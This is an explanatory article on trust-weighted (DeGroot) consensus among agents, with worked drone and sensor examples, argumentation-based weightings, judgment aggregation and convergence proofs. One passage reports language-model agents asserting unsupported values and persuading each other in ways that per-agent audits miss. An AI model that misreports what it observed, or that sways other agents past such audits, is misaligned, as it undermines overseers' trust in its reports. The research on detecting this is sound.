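# Consensus among AI agents with conflicting observations: trust-weighted averaging and when it converges

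## Agents, trust weights and the averaging rule

Trust-weighted averaging is a procedure by which several agents with different views of one thing arrive at a common view. Each agent repeatedly replaces its view with a weighted average of the views of the agents it listens to, usually including itself. The weights represent how much the agent trusts each of the others. The American statistician Morris DeGroot gave the procedure its general form in 1974, and most of the literature calls it the DeGroot model. Economists and sociologists use it to describe how opinions spread among people, and engineers use it to coordinate machines. *Recurrent Averaging Inequalities in Multi-Agent Control and Social Dynamics Modeling* (2019) traces the engineering work back to the early 2000s.

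An agent is anything that observes, holds a view and exchanges messages. *Trust-based Multiagent Consensus For Weightings Aggregation* (Yun and Croitoru, 2020) describes a hypothetical case in which three driverless cars, A, B and C, reach a very narrow roundabout at the same moment while four traffic drones watch. Drones 1 and 2 have a clear view from high up, drone 3 sees the scene from ground level, and drone 4's view is blocked. The claims about the scene conflict. According to one, car A will enter first and B will not. According to another, A will not go first because a pedestrian is crossing in front of it and B is coming fast, while a third has B moving slowly. The cars need a single description to act on, but nobody at the roundabout knows which is correct. The drones have only each other's reports and some idea of whose reports deserve attention.

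### The trust matrix and the rule

Number the agents from 1 to n and write v_ij for the weight that agent i gives to agent j's view. The table of all these weights is the trust matrix, V. Its entries are non-negative and each row sums to 1, so an agent that listens more to one source must listen less to another. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) compares influence to a finite resource that people divide between themselves and their peers; in an experiment by the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen, the resource took the form of chips. Yun and Croitoru give their drones this matrix:

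| | Weight on drone 1 | Weight on drone 2 | Weight on drone 3 | Weight on drone 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Drone 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Drone 3 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Drone 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Each row lists the weights a drone gives, and each column lists the weights it receives. Drone 4, whose view is blocked, gives itself a weight of only 0.1, and the other drones give it zero weight. The weights also define a graph, the trust network, with an arrow from i to j whenever i gives j positive weight. Here, drone 4 has arrows to the other three drones, but none of them has an arrow to drone 4.

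"Trust" here means only the weight an agent gives to a message, although a judgement about honesty or skill may be the reason for that weight. As Yun and Croitoru point out, a weight of zero can mean that agent i distrusts agent j or that i has never heard of j, and the arithmetic is the same either way. The model doesn't explain where the weights come from. Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, observes that philosophers mostly treat the weight as an outside input that expresses "something like the trust" between peers. He finds this odd, since a theory of beliefs should be able to express trust in terms of beliefs too.

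Let x_i(t) be agent i's view after t rounds. A round is one simultaneous update in which every agent averages the views it listens to, all taken as they stood at the end of the previous round:

x_i(t+1) = v_i1 x_1(t) + v_i2 x_2(t) + … + v_in x_n(t)

If we stack the views in a column x(t), the averaging rule becomes x(t+1) = V x(t), so after t rounds the views are x(t) = V^t x(0). The agents reach consensus if all their views approach the same limit. An average never lies outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so the highest view in the group can't rise and the lowest can't fall. The gap between them therefore never grows, but whether it shrinks to zero depends on the shape of the trust network.

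### Two agents and a distance

Suppose two agents measure the distance to the same stopped car. Agent 1 reads 10 m and agent 2 reads 16 m. Agent 1's trust row is (0.8, 0.2), so it relies mostly on its own reading. Agent 2's row is (0.4, 0.6). In the first round, agent 1 moves to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 16 = 11.2 m, and agent 2 moves to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 16 = 13.6 m. The gap has fallen from 6 m to 2.4 m. The two still disagree, so they average again with the same weights.

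| Round | Agent 1 (m) | Agent 2 (m) | Gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 13.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 11.68 | 12.64 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 11.87 | 12.26 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 11.95 | 12.10 | 0.15 |

Each round leaves 40% of the gap. To see why, subtract agent 1's new view from agent 2's: (0.4x_1 + 0.6x_2) − (0.8x_1 + 0.2x_2) = 0.4(x_2 − x_1). After ten rounds the two are less than a millimetre apart, though with these weights they never meet exactly. (Other arrangements do finish. Păun (2025), in *G Method and Finite-Time Consensus*, proves among other things that eight agents whose connections include the edges of a cube can all hold the exact average after three steps.)

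The limit is 12 m. It follows from the fact that averaging does not change the sum of twice agent 1's view and agent 2's view, 2x_1 + x_2. After one round, this sum is 2(0.8x_1 + 0.2x_2) + (0.4x_1 + 0.6x_2) = 2x_1 + x_2. Its starting value is 2 × 10 + 16 = 36. When both agents hold the same number, the sum is three times that number, so the number is 12. Agent 1's reading counts twice as much as agent 2's because agent 2 gives agent 1 a weight of 0.4, while agent 1 gives agent 2 a weight of 0.2. The two readings' shares in the result, two thirds and one third, are the agents' influence weights.

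The calculation does not check the estimates against the car's true distance, so the agents can agree on a wrong value. If the true distance is 15 m, agent 2 starts with an error of 1 m and ends with an error of 3 m, even though it then agrees exactly with agent 1.

### Where the model comes from

The psychologist John R. P. French Jr. published the first version of the rule in 1956, as a theory of social power. In his model, person A pulls on person B's opinion with a force proportional to A's power over B and to the distance between their opinions. B's own resistance pulls back towards B's old opinion, and within one unit of time B moves to the point where the forces cancel. If A's opinion is a, B's old opinion is b, the pull has strength p and the resistance has strength r, then the forces balance when p(a − b′) = r(b′ − b). B's new opinion is therefore b′ = (pa + rb)/(p + r), a weighted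 average of a and b. Agent 1 in the distance example moves as if its resistance were four times as strong as agent 2's pull. In most of his theorems French made all the strengths equal, so each person moved to the mean of their own opinion and the opinions of those with power over them.

In a chapter of Cartwright's *Studies in Social Power* (1959), the mathematician Frank Harary extended the theory by letting resistance differ from person to person, and worked out when a group reaches unanimity. According to Proskurnikov and Tempo's *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), Harary also corrected and proved conditions that French had stated without proof. (Their arrows run from the person with power to the person under it, the reverse of the direction used here.) He also noticed that the same process appears in probability theory. A Markov chain is a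 random process whose next state depends only on its present one, and its table of transition probabilities, like the table of weights, has non-negative entries and rows that sum to 1. Repeated averaging multiplies the table of weights by itself, and multiplying a chain's table by itself in the same way gives the probability of each state after many steps.

DeGroot came from statistics, where the problem was to merge several experts' subjective probabilities into one distribution. Proskurnikov and Tempo trace his rule to an earlier proposal that required solving an optimisation problem. Weighted averaging was a simpler substitute, and DeGroot iterated it. His agents hold whole probability distributions, and the rule averages each probability separately. If one drone gives cars A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of entering first, and another gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, then weights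 of 0.8 and 0.2 produce 0.52, 0.34 and 0.14, which still sum to 1. DeGroot also dropped French's restrictions on the matrix, so an agent may divide its trust in any way, including giving itself none. Mossel and Tamuz (2014), in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, describe his contribution as applying standard results on Markov processes to a social setting. That description seems slightly unfair to Harary, who had drawn the correspondence fifteen years earlier.

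The philosopher Keith Lehrer independently proposed the same rule in 1976 to explain how a community of experts can reach rational agreement, and he developed it with the mathematician Carl Wagner. In *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, Lehrer and Wagner start with a group whose members have discussed a question thoroughly but still assign different probabilities to a list of propositions, exactly one of which must be true. DeGroot treated averaging as a convenient procedure, while Lehrer and Wagner used it to make a claim about what the members of such a group ought to accept. That claim has drawn most of the philosophical criticism.

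### Voting, pooling, Bayes and the other "consensus"

A vote picks one of the options on the ballot, whereas averaging can give 12 m, which neither agent reported. Votes can also be weighted. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, consider a yes-or-no question on which each person has a known probability p of being right. If the judgements are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best rule weights each vote in proportion to log(p/(1 − p)). A voter who is right 90% of the time then outweighs five voters who are right 60% of the time, but not six. These weights follow from track records and are the same for everybody, whereas a trust matrix has a separate row of weights for each agent, and the rows may conflict.

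That conflict also distinguishes the rule from averaging once. Abramson, in *Some Selected Consensus Approaches*, divides weighted averages into one-step and iterative procedures. In a one-step procedure, a coordinator chooses a single set of weights, often equal, and announces the result (13 m in the example). Some studies found that equal weights work about as well as more sophisticated ones. Without a coordinator, one round of averaging leaves two agents with different averages because each used its own weights. Repeating the round combines the two sets of weights into a single set that neither agent chose.

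Bayesian updating differs more deeply, because it treats another agent's view as evidence. An agent has to compare how likely the other would be to hold that view if the proposition were true and if it were false. Suppose two drones each start at even odds on whether a pedestrian is crossing, look from different sides, and each arrive at a probability of 0.8. Any weighted average of their views is also 0.8. But if their observations were independent, each multiplied the odds by four, so together they give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94. The two methods also differ when agents exchange views repeatedly. When agent 1 averages in agent 2's 13.6 m in the second round of the distance example, 40% of that figure comes from agent 1's own earlier reading, and the averaging rule doesn't correct for counting it again. A Bayesian agent would have to work out who had heard what from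 whom, which quickly becomes very demanding in a network. This is one reason why, as *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) remarks, heuristic rules are often the more interesting case when agents act repeatedly.

Romeijn, building on a theorem by Christian Genest and Mark Schervish, shows that for two peers and one proposition, a weighted average equals a Bayesian update under particular assumptions about how the second peer's opinion relates to the truth. These assumptions require the first peer to expect the second's opinion, on average, to match its own, because otherwise it would have reason to change its opinion before hearing the second's. The assumptions are harder to satisfy with more agents, and philosophers dispute whether averaging is rational at all.

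Distributed computing uses the word "consensus" for a different problem. Several servers that hold copies of one database must agree on which transaction comes next, even if some of them crash or, in the harder version, send false messages. A protocol must ensure that all the working servers decide on the same value, that some server proposed that value, and that they decide in finite time. The averaging rule doesn't protect against such failures. If agent 2 broke down and sent "100 m" in every round, agent 1 would move its estimate a fifth of the way towards 100 m each time, until it was practically 100 m.

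### What the rule takes for granted

The equation x(t+1) = V x(t) uses the same V in every round, but people do not seem to keep their weights constant. Abramson reports an experiment by Herbert Moskowitz and Steve Bajgier in which panels and groups exchanging written estimates judged quantities such as the share of Purdue students on academic probation. DeGroot's model with constant weights described the groups poorly. Members with more spread-out distributions appeared to get less weight, and the weights took several iterations to settle. Models that gave more weight to members with narrower distributions predicted considerably better. The equation also allows a matrix V(t) that changes between rounds, and the group's range of views still cannot widen, but convergence is much harder to determine. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) calls it a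 continuing challenge, with only sufficient conditions known.

The agents' views must also be quantities that can be averaged, such as distances or probabilities. In *The Concept of Power*, the political scientist Robert Dahl noted that French's model needs opinions on a single measurable scale. DeGroot's model relaxes this only by letting an opinion be a vector of several numbers. Claims such as "a pedestrian is crossing" and "the road is clear" must be converted into numbers before they can be averaged.

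The agents make all their observations before round 1. After that, they only exchange and average the values they already have. If a drone flies closer for a second look during the rounds, the averaging rule does not include what it finds.

Finally, every agent must apply its row of weights and report the resulting view. The matrix can represent a stubborn agent, which puts a weight of 1 on itself and never changes its view, but it can't represent an agent that holds 11.2 m and reports 9 m.

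## Turning contradictory reports into numbers that can be averaged

Before the agents can average claims such as "car A enters first" and "car B enters first", they have to replace them with quantities whose in-between values mean something. Numbering the cars isn't enough. If A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, a report for A and a report for C average to B, which neither drone mentioned, and a different numbering could produce a different car.

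Contradictory reports sometimes rest on numbers. "B is fast" and "B is slow" may come from speed estimates of 40 km/h and 20 km/h, which the drones can average directly. Averaging point estimates works badly when the drones disagree about which of several things will happen. If one drone expects a car to pass an obstacle on the left and another expects it to pass on the right, the average of the two predicted paths goes through the obstacle.

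Probabilities over possible descriptions avoid this problem. The agents list complete descriptions of the scene, exactly one of which can be true, and average the probability of each one separately, as DeGroot's agents do. With equal weights, the two drones end up with a probability of one half for each side. But the list can get long, since five yes-or-no claims allow up to 32 combinations and twenty allow up to about a million. Agents built on language models also have to convert text into numbers. In *Belief Engine*, Yang, Flechtner and colleagues extract the arguments from such agents' messages and keep a single number for each agent's stance on a proposition. Their update rule works on log-odds, so it is closer to Bayesian updating than to averaging.

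Yun and Croitoru criticize earlier approaches for treating the exchanged information as a black box, even though one report can weaken another. Their drones average scores for argument weightings, which are functions that give each of several conflicting claims a number for how well it withstands the claims that attack it. The drones agree on how to weigh the claims instead of voting on which car goes first, and the resulting weights serve as their common description.

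### The roundabout as an attack graph

The drones' reports contain five claims. An attack graph, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, has one node per claim and an arrow from each claim to every claim it attacks.

| Claim | Content | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| a | A enters first, so B does not enter | b, d |
| b | A pedestrian is crossing in front of A and B is fast, so A does not enter first and B is not slow | none |
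| c | B is slow, so B does not enter first | b |
| d | C enters first, so A does not enter | e |
| e | B enters first, so C does not enter | a, c |

One claim can attack another without being attacked back. Claim e attacks d because B's entry keeps C out. Claim d does not attack e, even though B and C can't both be first, because d mentions only A. The three claims about who enters form a cycle in which a attacks e, e attacks d, and d attacks a.

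Many methods can turn such a graph into weights. Yun and Croitoru use five sets of numbers, w1 to w5, without explaining where each comes from. Three of them are easy to trace, because Bonzon, Delobelle and colleagues (2016) ran the main methods on the same graph in *A Comparative Study of Ranking-based Semantics for Abstract Argumentation*.

| Weighting | a (A first) | b (pedestrian, B fast) | c (B slow) | d (C first) | e (B first) |
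|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| w2 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| w3 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| w4 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| w5 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The first, w1, is the categoriser of Philippe Besnard and Anthony Hunter, also called the h-categoriser. A claim that nothing attacks gets weight 1, and any other claim x gets

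w(x) = 1 / (1 + the sum of the weights of x's attackers).

So b = 1 and c = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The other three depend on each other: a = 1/(2 + d), d = 1/(1 + e) and e = 1/(1.5 + a). Repeated substitution from any starting guess converges to a = 0.38, d = 0.65 and e = 0.53. These are the entries of w1.

In w2, a claim's weight is the product of (1 − weight) over its attackers, divided by 1.1. This formula comes from João Leite and João Martins's model of online debates, without the users' votes. In w4, the weight is the value of a game between a player who defends the claim and one who attacks it. The exact numbers in w3 match none of the methods that Bonzon and colleagues tested, but they put the claims in the order b, d, c, e, a, as do two methods that rank claims first by their number of attackers. The example includes w5, which puts the only unattacked claim last, so that it can be rejected.

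### Filtering and scoring the weightings

Before scoring anything, the drones agree on properties that an acceptable weighting must have, two in this example. The first, void precedence, requires every unattacked claim to rank strictly above every attacked one, which removes w5. The second ranks claims that attack themselves below all others. It removes nothing because no claim at the roundabout attacks itself, so w1 to w4 remain.

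The drones' choice of properties can leave them with only one weighting, or with none. Cardinality precedence requires a claim with fewer attackers to rank above a claim with more. Only w3 satisfies it, so if the drones had added it to their list, they would have had no other weighting to average with w3. Quality precedence ranks a claim lower if it has an attacker stronger than every attacker of its rival. Bonzon and colleagues note that no weighting can satisfy both properties. In the roundabout example, claim c has one attacker, b, and claim e has two weaker ones, a and c, so cardinality precedence ranks c above e, while quality precedence ranks e above c.

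Void precedence filters much less when a program builds the arguments from a logical knowledge base. According to *Ranking-based Argumentation Semantics Applied to Logical Argumentation (full version)* (2023), almost no arguments are then unattacked, because inconsistent arguments attack every argument within reach.

Each drone now divides a total score of 1 among the weightings it considers. The averaging rule then runs separately for each weighting, starting from the four drones' scores for it. It uses the trust matrix above, where drone 3's row is (0.35, 0.15, 0.50, 0). In the first round, drone 3's score for w3 therefore moves from 0.7 to 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.53. The table gives every score at the start and after one round, with the limit in the last row.

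| | w1 | w2 | w3 | w4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 0.4 → 0.30 | 0.3 → 0.30 | 0.3 → 0.37 | 0 → 0.03 |
| Drone 2 | 0 → 0.08 | 0.5 → 0.41 | 0.5 → 0.48 | 0 → 0.03 |
| Drone 3 | 0 → 0.14 | 0 → 0.18 | 0.7 → 0.53 | 0.3 → 0.15 |
| Drone 4 | 0 → 0.12 | 0.2 → 0.26 | 0.1 → 0.46 | 0.7 → 0.16 |
| Consensus | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.05 |

Each drone's scores still sum to 1 after the round, since all four weightings go through the same trust matrix.

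The influence weights give the limit without further rounds of averaging. They are π = (1/2, 1/3, 1/6, 0), the only weights that sum to 1 and satisfy πV = π. For the first entry, 1/2 × 0.75 + 1/3 × 0.2 + 1/6 × 0.35 = 1/2, and the same calculation confirms the other entries. The consensus score of w3 is then 1/2 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.7 = 0.43. Drone 4 put most of its score on w4, but the other drones give drone 4 no weight, so w4's consensus score of 0.05 comes entirely from drone 3.

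### Choosing the top weighting or blending them all

Yun and Croitoru offer two ways to use the final consensus scores. The drones can adopt the weighting with the highest score, here w3, or they can average each claim's weights under w1 to w4 in proportion to the scores. For claim e, the average is 0.20 × 0.53 + 0.32 × 0.78 + 0.43 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.55.

| | a (A first) | b (pedestrian, B fast) | c (B slow) | d (C first) | e (B first) |
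|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top weighting (w3) | 0.20 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Blend | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

(Yun and Croitoru print 0.40 for c in the blend, because they multiply scores that they have already rounded.)

Both outputs rank the pedestrian claim highest and A's claim lowest, so A should wait. They differ on which car should enter first, since C ranks above B under w3 but slightly below B in the blend. Three cars at a narrow roundabout need to decide exactly that, and Yun and Croitoru don't mention the difference.

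The structure of the graph supports B. Dung's most cautious method for sorting claims into accepted and rejected starts by accepting b, which nothing attacks. It then rejects a and c, which b attacks. Only a and c attack e, so it accepts e and rejects d. C comes out ahead in w3 because e has two attackers and d has only one, even though b defeats both of e's attackers.

The blend looks better here, but its correct result is fragile. The two weightings that rank C above B, w1 and w3, together have 63% of the consensus score. B wins because w2 scores it far above C, at 0.78 against 0.20. If w2 gave e a weight of 0.50, it would still rank the five claims in the same order, but the blend would put C first. The recipes were built to rank claims, and there is no basis for comparing a gap of 0.58 on one recipe's scale with a gap of 0.12 on another's. Picking the top weighting avoids mixing scales,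 but it ignores everyone who preferred another weighting, and there may be a tie for first place.

Neither output measures whether a pedestrian is there. All the formulas compute their weights from the attacks alone, and b scores close to 1 because no other claim attacks it. A drone with a clear view of an empty crossing can't correct this through its scores and would have to add a new claim that attacks b. In Yun and Croitoru's setup, each drone's position shapes its opinion of the formulas, but it is not obvious why a drone near the ground should prefer one formula to another.

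### Which properties survive blending

The top weighting comes from the filtered set, so it has every property the drones agreed on, but a blend is a new function and may lack some of them. A blend is certain to keep a property if the weightings with that property form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two members is also a member.

Void precedence passes this test. On a given graph, it requires a set of inequalities such as w(b) > w(a) and w(b) > w(c). If w(b) > w(a) and w′(b) > w′(a), multiplying each inequality by its share in the blend and adding the results shows that the blend also ranks b above a. The same argument covers cardinality precedence and the rule about claims that attack themselves, since the graph alone determines which claims must rank above which others.

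Averaging does not always preserve the "all different" property, which requires that no two claims have equal weight. Yun and Croitoru give an example in which three claims have weights (1, 0.5, 0) under one function and (0, 0.5, 1) under another. Each function gives the claims different weights, but the equal average of the two functions gives all three a weight of 0.5.

They also state that their result extends to most of the other properties in the literature, including counter-transitivity. That claim is too broad. Counter-transitivity requires that if y's attackers are at least as numerous and as strong as x's, then x ranks at least as high as y. The attackers' strength depends on the weighting, so the required inequality can change direction from one weighting to another. For a counterexample, let an unattacked claim of weight 1 attack three claims p, s and t, each of weight 0.5. Let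 s and t attack q, let p attack x, and let q attack y. Since p has one strong attacker and q has two weaker ones, counter-transitivity allows either order between p and q.

| | p | q | x (attacker: p) | y (attacker: q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weighting | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Second weighting | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Half-and-half blend | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.825 | 0.70 |

In the first weighting x has the stronger attacker, and in the second y does. Both weightings rank the one with the stronger attacker lower, as they should. In the blend, x has the stronger attacker but still ranks above y. Drones whose rankings must satisfy counter-transitivity would therefore have to check the blend itself.

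### When logic links the claims

If the cars accept every claim whose weight in the blend exceeds one half, they accept b, d and e, and so conclude both that B enters first and that C enters first. A general objection to averaging is that, when logic links the claims, the group can end up with a description that no member would accept. The field of judgment aggregation studies this problem. *Judgment aggregation and the discursive dilemma* (Dietrich, 2012) defines the field as the theory of how a group could or should form yes-or-no judgements on several propositions from its members' judgements. Hofer-Szabó's *Judgment aggregation* illustrates it with a family that will go hiking if the mood is right and there is time.

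| | Mum | Dad | Bob | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right mood? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Enough time? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Go hiking? | Yes | No | No | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each person's are consistent. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2017) traces this problem from Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager's paradox about courts to the philosopher Philip Pettit's "discursive dilemma", which Christian List and Pettit then turned into an impossibility theorem. Roughly, no procedure can accept all consistent sets of individual judgements, treat all members alike and all propositions alike, and always return a complete and consistent set of collective judgements. Unequal trust drops the equal treatment of members, but that alone does not guarantee consistency. If Mum, Dad and Bob have influence weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the weighted majority is still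 yes, yes and no.

One reply is that the rounding, not the averaging, produced the contradiction. If each member puts probability 1 on their own set of answers and all have equal influence, the averaged probabilities are 2/3 for the mood, 2/3 for the time and 1/3 for both together. These are coherent, because an average of probability distributions is always a probability distribution. The reply is correct but has two limits. First, it requires the same trust matrix for every claim. If the family trusted Mum about the mood and the time and Dad about hiking, it would get incoherent probabilities of 1, 1 and 0. That is awkward, because it is natural to want to trust different drones on different subjects. Second, coherent averages can still look odd to everyone. Suppose one drone gives "pedestrian" and "B is fast" a probability of 0.9 each, another gives them 0.1 each, and both drones consider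 the two claims independent. The even average is 0.5 for each claim and 0.41 for both together, but independence would require 0.25 for both together. Lehrer and Wagner's paper is about this "independence issue".

A car must either enter the roundabout or wait, so the group eventually has to turn a probability such as 0.55 into a yes or a no. It can round only the premises and derive the conclusion from them, in which case the family goes hiking against the wishes of two of its three members. It can vote only on the conclusion, in which case the family stays at home without an agreed reason. A third option comes from belief merging, a branch of logic that combines conflicting databases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* explains that its operators lead to distance-based procedures for groups. In a typical version, the group picks the consistent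 description that differs from its members' descriptions in the fewest places. In the family's case, Mum's, Dad's and Bob's sets of answers each have a total distance of 4, and "no, no, no" has 5. The result is always consistent, but here it is a three-way tie, which unequal influence weights could break.

For argument weightings, the objection applies even before any drone averages anything. The h-categoriser alone gives d and e more than one half. Under w3, the claims above one half include both "B is slow" and "B is not slow". A weight measures how well a claim stands up to its attackers, and two rival claims can both do fairly well. The cars therefore need a further rule for choosing a description, such as taking claims in descending order of weight and skipping any that conflict with one already taken. Applied to the blend, this rule gives b and e, the same result as Dung's method.

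### Agents that observe different features

So far all the agents have reported on the same list of things, but real sensors often don't. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Explainable Belief Harmonization under Dynamic Epistemic Partitions*, consider a laser scanner, a camera and an ultrasonic sensor that distinguish road surfaces at different resolutions. A sensor that can't tell two surfaces apart must give them the same probability. If rain blurs the camera so that two of its categories merge, surfaces it can no longer tell apart may still have different probabilities. The repair is to replace those probabilities with their average. Kostka and Chudziak prove that this is the only repair that keeps the total probability of each merged category unchanged.

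Such a constraint can destroy information when averaging is repeated. Suppose the scanner assigns 0.1 to wet road and 0.5 to ice, while the camera can't distinguish the two and assigns 0.3 to each. Each sensor gives equal weight to its own report and the other's. After one round the scanner holds 0.2 and 0.4. The camera computes the same averages, but the constraint forces it to reset both to 0.3. After two rounds the scanner holds 0.25 and 0.35, and in the limit it holds 0.3 for each, like the camera. The scanner's evidence for ice over wet road is lost because the averaging rule treats the camera's inability to distinguish them as a judgment that they are equally likely.

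A better approach is to require agreement only on what both agents observe. *6G Reasoning Agent Societies* (Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) does this with a trust sheaf. Here, a sheaf lists the quantities each agent tracks and, for each link, the quantities both linked agents track. Before two agents compare views, each drops whatever the other doesn't track. In the paper's example, three language-model agents, u, v and z, monitor a mobile-phone cell and score it from 0 to 100. Agents u and v are each linked to z but not to each other.

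| Agent | User load | Signalling | Mobility stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | not tracked | 85 | 55 |
| v | 52 | not tracked | 58 |
| z | 44 | 80 | 57 |

Agents u and z differ by 5 in signalling and −2 in mobility stress, while v and z differ by 8 in user load and 1 in mobility stress. Each agent then continuously moves its scores towards its neighbours' scores on the quantities they share, faster across links with more trust, until all these differences are zero. If z holds its scores fixed, u ends at 80 for signalling and 57 for mobility stress, and v ends at 44 for user load and 57 for mobility stress. So u and v agree on mobility stress without having exchanged a message, but u still has no score for user load.

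Trust matters less here than in a trust matrix. Chergui and colleagues show that it affects how fast the agents agree but not which agreements are possible. If all three agents are free to move, it doesn't affect which agreement they reach either. Each link has one trust weight that applies in both directions, so whatever one end gains the other loses, and each quantity settles at the plain average of the starting values of the agents that track it: 48 for user load, 82.5 for signalling and about 56.7 for mobility stress. In DeGroot's model, agent 1 had twice the influence of agent 2 because trust could differ by direction. Chergui and colleagues' method also needs the agents that track a quantity to be connected, directly or through others that track it. If z did not track mobility stress, the method could not bring u and v to agree on it.

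An agent can still influence others by reporting a quantity it doesn't track, even if the comparison leaves that quantity out. In another of the paper's examples, u asserts a user load of 70 with no data to support it. Agent v, whose own counters indicate about 35, reads the message and reports 52. An audit that compares each agent's report with what that agent can observe penalises u and passes v, because v does track user load. Chergui and colleagues prove that auditing agents one at a time misses exactly the part of the deviation that comes from statistical dependence between the messages. With five agents running the Mistral 7B model, the missed share was 10% when the agents worked alone and 23% when each read all the others' messages. The 10% comes from a counter they all share, so about 13 percentage points are due to the agents persuading each other. *Preregistered Belief Revision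 Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) addresses this weakness with a protocol that separates the exchange of messages from the conditions under which an agent may change its belief, so that agreement alone doesn't count as evidence.

### Consensus without numbers

Some researchers keep the claims as logical statements and replace the averaging. In *BeliefFlow*, by Schwind, Inoue and colleagues, each agent ranks all possible situations by plausibility and believes whatever is true in the most plausible ones. When an agent hears a statement, it moves the situations where that statement is true up its ranking. Agents talk in pairs, in random order.

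Their example has three people. Alice believes there will be a lockdown tomorrow. Bob has heard nothing about it and assumes that transport will run. Charles believes there won't be a lockdown, but that transport would stop if there were one. Alice tells Bob, who now believes there will be a lockdown with transport running. She also tells Charles, who is more reluctant to change his mind. He stops denying the lockdown but doesn't accept it either, and now believes only that transport won't run if there is one. When he tells Alice this, she concludes that there will be a lockdown and transport will stop. She tells Bob, Bob tells Charles, and after five messages all three agree. None of them held this view at the start, and it combines Alice's belief with Charles's conditional, which no weighted average of "yes" and "no" could do.

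Schwind and colleagues prove that the agents always reach a consensus if information can travel from every agent to every other, and that no agent ever holds contradictory beliefs. In simulations with 20 agents and four yes-or-no variables, half of the runs on well-connected networks finished within 500 messages, while runs on sparse networks could take tens of thousands.

The agents' consensus is harder to predict than in DeGroot's model, where the trust matrix and the starting views determine the result. Schwind's *How can we characterize consensus in a network of agents?* (AIhub, 2026) describes a newer result. If the initial beliefs are compatible, the consensus combines all of them. If they conflict, the same agents with the same beliefs can reach different consensuses depending on who talks to whom first. The new paper characterises exactly which consensuses are possible, so one can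 check whether a false claim could become the consensus. The check requires knowing the whole network, and Schwind cautions against reading the results as predictions about real communities.

*Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* (Kataoka, Euzenat and Hasebe, 2026) also models agents, giving each one both a numerical opinion, such as 0.6 in favour of a tram line, and a set of logical beliefs about trams, traffic and taxes. Opinions spread by averaging and beliefs by distance-based merging. If Alice believes that a tram would reduce traffic jams and Bob believes that it would raise taxes, the merged belief is that it would do both. A further step keeps each agent's opinion coherent with its beliefs. In simulations, this coherence increased the number of belief echo chambers, which are groups that share a view and listen mostly to themselves, but each contained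 fewer agents. Making each agent more coherent did not bring the group closer to a common description, though some splitting is built into the model because agents ignore neighbours who differ from them too much.

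## When repeated averaging ends in agreement

Agents that keep averaging can fail to agree because their views never settle or because they settle on different values. Two agents that copy each other, with trust rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), swap 10 m and 16 m in every round. Two stubborn agents, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), keep their starting values, so they agree only if they start with the same one, such as 12 m. For any trust matrix, we therefore need to ask whether the views settle, whether they settle on one value, and whether this happens from every starting point or only from some.

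### The exact condition

The agents reach consensus from every starting point if and only if some power V^k of the trust matrix V has a column with no zeros. Equivalently, the trust network has exactly one closed group, and that group is aperiodic. A closed group is a set of agents who can all reach one another through chains of trust and who give no weight to anyone outside the set. It is aperiodic if the lengths of its cycles have no common divisor greater than 1.

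The entry of V^k in row i and column j is the weight of agent j's starting view in agent i's view after k rounds. It is positive exactly when a chain of k arrows leads from i to j in the trust network. Column j therefore has no zeros when every agent, including j, has a chain of exactly k arrows to j.

Suppose column j of V^k has no zeros, so every agent has a chain of length k to j. Any network has at least one closed group, since following the arrows from any agent eventually leads into a set with no way out. There can't be two, because chains can't leave a closed group and j can't belong to both. The closed group must also be aperiodic. If all its cycle lengths were multiples of some d above 1, its members would fall into d classes, with every arrow leading from one class to the next in a fixed cycle. Chains of length k from two different classes would then end in different classes, so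 they couldn't both end at j.

Suppose there is exactly one closed group, it is aperiodic, and j belongs to it. Every agent has a chain to j, because an agent without one would have to lead into a second closed group. These chains can differ in length, but the column condition needs them all to have the same length. We can lengthen a chain by adding round trips from j back to j. If j has round trips of 2 and 3 arrows, it also has round trips of 4, 5, 6 and every greater number of arrows. More generally, because the group is aperiodic, the lengths of j's round trips have no common divisor above 1, so they can be combined to make every sufficiently large number. For a large enough k, we can therefore extend every agent's chain to exactly k arrows, so column j of V^k has no zeros.

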